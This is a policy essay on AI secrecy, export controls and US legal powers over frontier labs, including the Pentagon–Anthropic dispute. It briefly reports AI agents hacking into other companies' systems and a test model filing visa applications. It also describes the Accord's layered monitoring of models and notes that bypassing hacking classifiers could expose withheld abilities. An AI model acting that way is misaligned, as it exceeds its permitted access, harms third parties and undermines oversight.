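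In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that its conferences on cryptography might violate arms-export rules. Stanford's lawyers took the warning seriously enough that Hellman presented his students' papers for them at a conference that autumn. In 1978 the government used a law that lets it keep patent applications secret to impose secrecy orders on two inventions, a cipher device by the computer scientist George Davida and a voice scrambler. After public protests, it withdrew both orders within months. Justice Department lawyers advised the same year that using the export rules to stop people from publishing cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

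The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, considered seeking powers over cryptography like those the Atomic Energy Act gave over nuclear research, but he ended up with a voluntary system. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers send papers to the NSA before publication but be free to ignore its advice. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented. The arrangement resembled Breit's committee, but Breit's reviewers were fellow physicists who shared the authors' fear of Germany. Many cryptographers distrusted the NSA because its job included breaking codes like theirs, and open research in cryptography continued to grow.

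Controls on products lasted longer. American law treated encryption software as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. For much of the 1990s, they could easily get one for mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use had 2<sup>88</sup> times as many possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in about eight days by trying possible keys on computers at his institutions.

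The rules also treated the same information differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a book that contained encryption code but not of a disk with the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained that speech. The appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place.

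The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. People disagree about whether the lawsuit or business pressure deserves more credit, but business pressure seems the stronger explanation. Bernstein's victories concerned source code, while the new rules also covered the finished products that companies wanted to sell. American firms had complained for years that foreign competitors already sold strong encryption, and online shopping had made encryption a normal part of commerce.

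Export controls kept many foreign users on weak encryption for most of a decade. The controls also did lasting damage because the weak settings stayed in widely used software. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force some modern browsers to use those settings.

### Which history AI resembles

| | Nuclear weapons in the 1940s | Cryptography in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 | Closer match |
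|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Government | Companies, universities and government | Mainly investors and customers | Cryptography |
| Who holds the knowledge | A small core within one project | Researchers in many countries | Staff at several competing labs | Nuclear, in part |
| Civilian buyers | None for the bomb | Banks, software companies and web users | Businesses and the public | Cryptography |
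| Nearest rival | Four years behind | Roughly level | Months behind on public models | Cryptography |
| What the secret is | Designs and production methods | Mathematical methods | Weights and research methods | Mixed |

Frontier AI labs differ from the Manhattan Project most clearly in that they depend on paying customers. The government funded the bomb and was its only user, so keeping it secret lost no sales. A frontier lab that stopped selling its best models would lose revenue it could have spent on the next ones, so a government that wanted complete secrecy might have to replace that money. Customers would also lobby against the restrictions, as they did over encryption.

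AI looks more like the bomb in the number of people who know the important methods. Aschenbrenner estimates that only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of a breakthrough, compared with about 1,250 people in one per cent of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. If he is right, AI methods would be easier to protect, at least inside one company. But several labs compete for staff and customers, and each may fear that another will get ahead if it holds back. Joliot had the same fear in 1939. American physicists agreed to censor themselves only once they had a common enemy whose armies were overrunning Europe.

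Secrecy also protects less of a lead when rivals are close behind. A foreign customer who couldn't buy strong encryption from an American company in the 1990s could often buy it from a company elsewhere. Someone denied the best American AI today can download an open-weight model that is only months behind. AI would become more like nuclear weapons in this respect if automated research gave one lab or country a much larger lead.

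AI research methods are like the mathematics of cryptography, since a capable rival may discover them independently. They can also be easy to pass on, like the basic hydrogen-bomb design, which Wellerstein says someone could give away on the back of a napkin. Advanced chips are more like enriched uranium because they are physical, scarce and difficult to make. Wellerstein's view that controls on materials matter more than secrecy therefore gives some support to chip export controls.

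Model weights differ from both, since a rival can't work them out from a few clues but a thief can copy them. Their nearest equivalent may be a cryptographic system's secret key. Cryptographers routinely publish their methods and let millions of people use their systems while keeping the keys private. Labs keep weights private in the same way, though distillation makes the protection less complete.

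## The US policy of spreading American AI

The US government relaxed its controls on encryption partly because foreign customers could buy equivalent products elsewhere. American AI policy has followed similar reasoning since 2025. The government wants companies and governments worldwide to use American chips and models, and it helps American firms sell them. A government that wanted strong secrecy would have to reverse this policy or find a way to maintain secrecy alongside it.

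### Why adoption might matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the academic case in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the technologies that shift the balance of power are general ones, such as electricity and computers, and that they make a country richer only as firms in many industries learn to use them, which has usually taken decades. He rejects a common explanation that some countries overtake others by dominating new industries early.

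In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American factories and to the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers the country trained. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because American firms of all kinds adopted computers more widely than Japanese firms did.

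On this theory, a country gains more when thousands of hospitals, factories and government offices use good models well than when one lab has the best model. A state that restricted access to its best models would therefore hurt itself.

Ding's theory rests on a handful of industrial revolutions, though, in which technology spread slowly enough for schools and ordinary firms to decide the outcome. If automated research moves as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, having the best model could matter before wide adoption does. Ding's history is the better guide if that research runs into bottlenecks.

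David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's first "AI czar", made the political case for spreading American AI. In speeches and interviews in 2025, he measured the AI race by market share, saying the United States would win if most of the world's AI ran on American chips and models and lose if it ran on Chinese ones. His reasoning comes from the software business, where developers write for the platform with the most users, which attracts still more users. By this reasoning, a country that can't buy American chips will buy from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and may remain its customer.

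Ding cares about how widely a country adopts AI at home, while Sacks counts sales abroad, though people often confuse the two arguments. If Ding is right, selling the best AI to everyone also strengthens every buyer's economy, which is much less welcome when the buyer is a rival than when it is an ally.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the export programme

In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports. It sorted countries into three groups: about 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. The rule was also the first American export control written for model weights, and would have required companies to get a licence to send those of the most powerful closed models to much of the world.

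On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials complained that it would have burdened American companies and demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status.

The White House set out the new approach in July in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens by calling American technological dominance a national security imperative. A year later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) restated the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, more AI infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy. The plan also encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, which is the opposite of secrecy.

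An executive order issued with the plan created the American AI Exports Program, which promotes "full-stack" American AI abroad, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A full stack is everything a buyer needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Groups of companies propose packages, and the Commerce Department chooses which ones get help from federal lenders and diplomats.

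From the start, the plan combined spreading American AI with protecting it. The law firm Skadden noted the plan's emphasis on export controls, intellectual property and national security screening in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). US diplomacy also combines the two aims. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They want to strengthen AI supply chains and promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

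US policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling China the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. The administration reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued, much as Sacks had, that Chinese labs would do less to build up Huawei if they used Nvidia's chips.

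Few Chinese companies have bought the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese try to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The H200 remained the best chip China could buy. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, this time to cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power.

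American policy on models was more consistent. Apart from the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, the government let companies decide whom to sell to. Sacks kept some influence after he left his post. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21, 2026, but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. On June 2 he signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, which made the government's review of new models voluntary.

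### The White House Accord

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On September 29, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six executives signed it, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

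Each company is to set up four layers of control:

1. Its own technical controls monitor what its models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and stop them from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

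The Accord creates no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law.

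None of the four layers limits who may buy a model or when. The Accord might make labs slightly less secretive, since an outside auditor would see more of what goes on inside them. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the layers involves telling the public what the auditor found.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Five days later, on October 4, he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles,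 according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Sacks is an outside adviser.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which gave it 120 days to report, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its report is therefore due around February 12, 2027, about six weeks after a new Congress sits. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter also proposes that the Force examine whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

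At the meeting, the leaders commissioned a separate study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relays. Earlier that week, they had warned companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about such problems.

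### Whether an intelligence chief changes the policy

Trump's second AI czar, Jay Clayton, runs the country's intelligence agencies, whereas his first was a technology investor. That looks like a move towards treating AI as a secret weapon, and some earlier events are consistent with this. Intelligence agencies had been asking for a bigger part in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. In June, a presidential memo had told Clayton's future office, the FBI and others to keep up "deep, proactive" partnerships with the AI industry. The memo also called for a classified annex within 90 days, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

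Clayton told CNBC on September 30 that "super intelligence is a national security issue", but he concluded that the United States should keep building it. He rejected a pause and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. He offered aviation as a model, where the government promoted the industry and safety together. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports these remarks and adds that the charter calls for action against AI threats without overregulation that could stifle innovation and competition.

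Clayton became intelligence director only in August. He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets mostly by requiring companies to disclose information. Kupor has a similar outlook. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims for itself, but he opposes a broad slowdown because rivals would carry on.

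The appointment has so far changed who in government hears about AI problems, but not which models the public can buy. That could still change, because officials can only classify models they know exist, and a working system for reporting incidents would give them a much better view of the labs' internal models.

Officials have also changed how they describe the goal. Sacks talked about market share. Clayton talks about staying ahead, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports. Withholding a product makes it hard to win market share, but a government trying to stay ahead might decide to hide its lead.

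### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. Attorney General Todd Blanche had created it in a memo dated October 13 to coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and to work with Clayton's group. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they bring charges or settle a case, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force absorbs an earlier one from January, whose main job was to challenge state AI laws in court.

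Blanche's memo concerns misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It also assigns the task force to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors could presumably pursue someone who stole a model's weights or opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil a model. Such cases would protect American AI without restricting its sale.

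Trump showed no sign of changing course. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### What restriction would cost

Foreign buyers have alternatives to American models. In July 2026, a month after the export order against Anthropic, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. A company that downloads K3 can run it on its own computers, and no official in Washington or Beijing can switch it off. This appeals to a foreign bank or ministry that has just seen Anthropic's newest models become unavailable overnight, even if K3 is somewhat worse.

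American labs could hold back new models for roughly as long as Chinese models lag behind before their products were no better than the free Chinese ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, cites estimates of three to eight months for China's leading models. If every American lab had to wait six months before selling a new model abroad, the wait would use up the whole lead on Epoch's figure and three-quarters of it on the highest estimate Ferren cites.

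That calculation assumes Chinese labs would keep up their pace. But a delay would also slow any lab that relies on distilling American models, so the lead might last somewhat longer.

Ferren, who used to work on cyber policy at the Defense Department, is more worried about lost trust. Ferren thinks allies will not adopt a model that the US government might cut off without warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other leaders that the June order showed the danger of relying on American models. Complaints from politicians are weaker evidence of lost trust than cancelled contracts, but governments plan their computer systems years ahead, so a single cut-off could affect what they buy for a long time.

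Ferren also argues that restricting AI models takes tools away from defenders. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at finding weaknesses in software, the White House hoped that American companies and agencies would use such models to repair their systems before rivals had anything similar. Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have these models, even if some attackers get access. He counts allies among these defenders because American bases in countries such as Japan depend on local power and water.

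Ferren's argument works better against a sudden ban than against a staged release. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access, gives defenders the tools without a public launch, and he calls such programmes "a strong start". He doubts that they can reach enough people, because labs that become publicly traded may not want to keep paying for them. He also supports tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, so he does not oppose restriction in general.

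Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that markets reveal which ideas work by letting firms try them and fail. He objects that if the government owned part of the AI industry, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical solutions to develop. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

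Thierer was writing about public ownership and government stakes in AI companies, but his point also applies to secrecy. If only approved organisations may use the best model, someone has to choose them. A drug company on the list could design medicines with an AI that its competitors can't buy, and every company would have a reason to lobby for a place. The policy of spreading AI already involves some of this, because the Commerce Department picks which export packages to support, but a company it turns down can still sell its products.

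### Selling the second-best

A government could promote American AI abroad and still keep secrets by letting companies sell good models everywhere while they kept their best ones internal. The United States did something similar with GPS. Until May 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate and kept the precise one for itself, and companies still built products on the weaker signal.

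Ding's theory is easily compatible with spreading older models while keeping the newest ones secret. If a country grows stronger because millions of people learn to use AI well, they can learn most of it on a six-month-old model. Sacks's version is harder to reconcile with this split, since foreign customers will choose the American product only while it is better than the Chinese one. The split is also harder to maintain if the secret models are the ones defenders need most.

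Chip policy has been a small test of the idea. The US lets China buy Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls the company's second-tier chip, but not its top-tier chips. China has ordered few H200s. China is a special case, because it wants its own chip industry and has reason to fear depending on an American supplier. Other countries may be less determined, but since June some of them have had the same fear.

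## The legal powers that could impose secrecy on a private lab

To make American companies keep their best models from the public, the government would need either their agreement or a legal power to force them. Congress has not passed a law specifically for making commercial AI models secret. The existing powers come from older laws on government documents, nuclear weapons, patents, trade and war production, and each covers only part of what a lab does.

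### Classification

Officials classify most government secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. An authorized official can mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release would do. The marking takes effect immediately and doesn't need a judge's approval. But the order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government.

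A model that a lab trains with its own money, staff and data fails that test, however dangerous the model is. Regulating access to the model wouldn't put it under the government's "control", because the order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information, and no agency originates a private lab's model.

Officials can classify a version of a model that a lab builds for the government under contract. They can also classify the results of tests that government staff run on any model.

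A president could rewrite the order in a day to drop the ownership test. However, an executive order instructs federal agencies, so the president would still need a statute to bind a company that had signed no agreement with the government.

### Nuclear law and patent secrecy

The "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act applies whether or not the government owns the information, and the government can ask a court to block publication immediately. But the Act covers AI only where it involves nuclear weapons or nuclear fuel. Officials could use it to keep a model's answers about bomb design secret. A government lawyer might also argue that a model able to explain bomb design must have secret data in its weights, which would make the entire weights file secret. That argument is untested, and it would also apply to open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Congress would have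 to pass a new law to treat AI research itself the same way.

Patent secrecy orders can also reach private inventors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025). Neither the inventor nor anyone else who knows of the invention may then disclose it. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent, be fined and be imprisoned for up to two years. In peacetime the government must renew each order every year. The list of subjects that trigger a review is classified (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*), so an applicant may never learn what caused the order.

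At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government imposed 356 new ones that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, but none on private inventors. *Your patent sucks*, a video on secrecy orders, gives a later, unofficial count of 6,543 in force, with 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

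A lab can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Patent applications explain how an invention works, which a lab wouldn't want to do with an algorithmic secret, and they don't contain model weights. A lab that does want a patent can often publish its method first and apply later, so the method is already public by the time officials see the application. Nestor argues that a patent reform that took effect in 2013 weakened secrecy orders by giving inventors more room to do this.

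### Export controls

The Commerce Department has a much more useful power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a licence before anyone sends products, software or technical know-how abroad. It can apply this requirement to a whole category of goods or to particular countries, buyers and uses.

The Commerce Department can also act against one company without writing a general rule. It sends an "is informed" letter to notify the company that it now needs a licence for a particular product, customer or destination. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or consult anyone beforehand. It used this method to stop Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025. Congress also exempted export decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a company has few grounds to sue apart from the Constitution.

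These controls also apply inside the United States, under the "deemed export" rule. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents and people with asylum don't count as foreign nationals under the rule. Suppose the Commerce Department required a licence to share a lab's training methods with anyone from India. An Indian engineer on a work visa would have to stop working on those methods until the lab got a licence, while an Indian colleague with a green card could continue. Such a requirement would divide the staff by immigration status even if the government classified none of the lab's research.

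Export law applies more clearly to copying a model's weights than to selling access to the model. In past guidance on cloud computing, the department said that a customer who only uses software on a supplier's servers has not received the software, so it has not been exported. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models is the main test of how far this power extends.

Export controls also can't directly stop an American company from selling to Americans at home. They might do so indirectly, because a lab that can't tell which customers are foreign may have to withdraw the model from everyone to be sure it complies. The rules don't cover published material either, so they largely don't apply to a lab that has already posted a model's weights for anyone to download.

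### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president declare an emergency over a threat that comes mostly from abroad and then block dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. Orders can take effect as soon as the president signs them, and they bind everyone under American jurisdiction. A president could use them to forbid labs from serving a list of Chinese companies, but the act would normally not cover a sale by an American lab to an American hospital, because no foreigner would have an interest in it.

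Congress has also barred presidents from using this Act to restrict the flow of books, films, news and other information across borders. Federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked orders against the video app TikTok in 2020. A lab could argue that a model's answers are information of the same kind.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president make a company accept defence orders and fill them before anyone else's. It also lets the government demand information from industry, which can reveal a hidden model to officials but doesn't keep it secret from the public. In 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used this power to require labs to report large training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

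The president might try to use the Act to keep a model off the market, since it allows the government to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. But to control how a material is distributed among civilian buyers, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. It is hard to call a model scarce when a lab can copy it at almost no cost. The chips that run it could more plausibly be called scarce. If the military claimed enough of a lab's computing power, the lab might have to delay a public release even without a ban. The Act's main powers are temporary and lapse unless Congress renews them.

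### Contracts and clearances

A government can obtain secrecy through contracts as well as orders. A contract can require a lab to vet its staff, give the government a version of its model that nobody else gets, or ask permission before publishing. For classified work, the lab also needs a facility clearance, an official approval to handle secrets that comes with inspections and limits on foreign ownership.

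Officials can write contract terms quickly, but clearances are slow. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them, and usually only for the work they cover. A lab could build a secret model for the military while selling a similar one to the public. To stop the public sales, the government would have to offer enough money, or threaten to take away enough business, to make the lab give up its other customers.

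### Constitutional limits

Without a suitable law, a president can't simply invoke national security. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had given him no power to do it.

Even when a law authorizes secrecy, the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to stop people from publishing. Courts presume that an order forbidding speech in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional unless the government has a very strong justification. The usual example of a permissible restraint is a ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War.

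Nestor asks how the government could suppress what a private inventor has worked out if it couldn't suppress its own classified documents. But the newspapers that published those documents were reporting on an intense political debate, and a court may treat instructions for a dangerous machine differently, as Judge Warren did in the hydrogen-bomb case. Nestor accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order.

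Such cases also rarely get a full hearing. A couple named Damnjanovic invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, received a secrecy order and later sued the Air Force, partly on free-speech grounds. By then the government had lifted the order, so the court declined to rule on the free-speech claim because the injury was in the past. The government can therefore silence someone for years and avoid a ruling by lifting the order before a court decides the case. If an AI lab's lead lasts only months, even a short order could do most of the harm that a longer one would.

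The First Amendment most clearly protects researchers who want to publish a paper about their methods. Whether it protects model weights is an open question. Courts sided with Daniel Bernstein in the 1990s because people write and read source code to exchange ideas. Nobody writes weights by hand or reads them like a text, which makes them seem more like a machine part. But researchers do share open weights to study and modify them, and a lab that trains a model to answer one way rather than another makes choices that resemble an editor's.

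Even if a court agreed that publishing a model is speech, it could still uphold an order against publishing it. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The government would presumably make the same argument about a model that can break into computers. Selling access raises the separate question of whether a model's output is protected speech, since the customer receives only its answers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

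The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so a lab whose weights the government seized would have a strong claim to compensation. A ban on selling the model is less clearly a taking. Courts weigh how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. A lab that could still use the model internally and sell it to federal agencies would not have lost all of the model's value.

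The Invention Secrecy Act has its own compensation scheme, but, as Nestor recounts, a 1980 congressional report called the right to payment "more illusory than real". The Damnjanovics eventually received $63,000. A frontier lab could claim billions, which might deter a government from imposing secrecy, but having to pay would not make the secrecy illegal.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

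In early 2026 the government tried to force Anthropic, a frontier lab, to permit military uses of its model that the company had refused to allow. The dispute was with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and did not concern secrecy.

Anthropic had supplied Claude to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the department told the company to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The restrictions were contract terms, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that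 Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or tamper with military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since designating Anthropic a risk implied that it endangered national security, while compelling it to provide Claude implied that it was essential to national security.

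Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. He never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the Act's power to compel a lab remains untested.

In March the department designated Anthropic a risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, supported Anthropic in the California case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, a federal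 appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation challenged there. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of interfering with military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The government justified its three actions only with a four-page memo, written after two of them. The department had also kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here", which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

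The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", whereas the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That reading is very broad, since every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests.

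The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Even so, the government "only had to win once" to create risks for the company and its customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

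If a lab refused a request to keep a model secret, the government could probably stop buying from it and, on the D.C. Circuit's reading, might find grounds to exclude it from defence work. Neither court was asked whether the government could stop the public from using a model, and neither supply chain law gives it that power. The prospect of losing defence business may still make some labs comply. Litigation is also slow compared with the life of a frontier model. The main rulings came six and seven months after the ban, which is longer than open-weight models lag behind frontier models on average, though a court can suspend an order sooner.

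### What the government could do without a new law

Existing law gives the government the most power over foreigners' access and over its own test results. It gives the government no clear power to stop a lab from announcing a privately built model or selling it to Americans. To do that, the government would need a new statute or the lab's consent.

| Power | Hide that a model exists | Restrict who may use it | Keep weights and methods secret | Keep test results secret |
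|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Only for government models | Only for government models | Only if the government owns them or had them made | Yes, for the government's own tests |
| Atomic Energy Act | No | Only for nuclear information | Only for nuclear information | Only for nuclear information |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | Only if use would reveal the invention | Only methods in a patent application | No |
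| Export controls | No | Foreign users, though remote use is disputed | Yes, from foreigners, including some staff | Only technical details, from foreigners |
| Emergency economic powers | No | Some foreign users | Some transfers to foreigners | Doubtful |
| Defense Production Act | No | Can put the government first; a public ban is doubtful | No | No |
| Supply chain laws | No | Only in defence work | No | No |
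| Contracts and clearances | If the lab agrees | If the lab agrees | If the lab agrees | If the lab agrees |

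## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that under export controls it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until July 1. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

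### From release to shutdown

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to the organisations in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme. On June 9 it released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners received it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A way around the classifiers might therefore give the public some of the abilities Anthropic had held back.

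American and British officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports.

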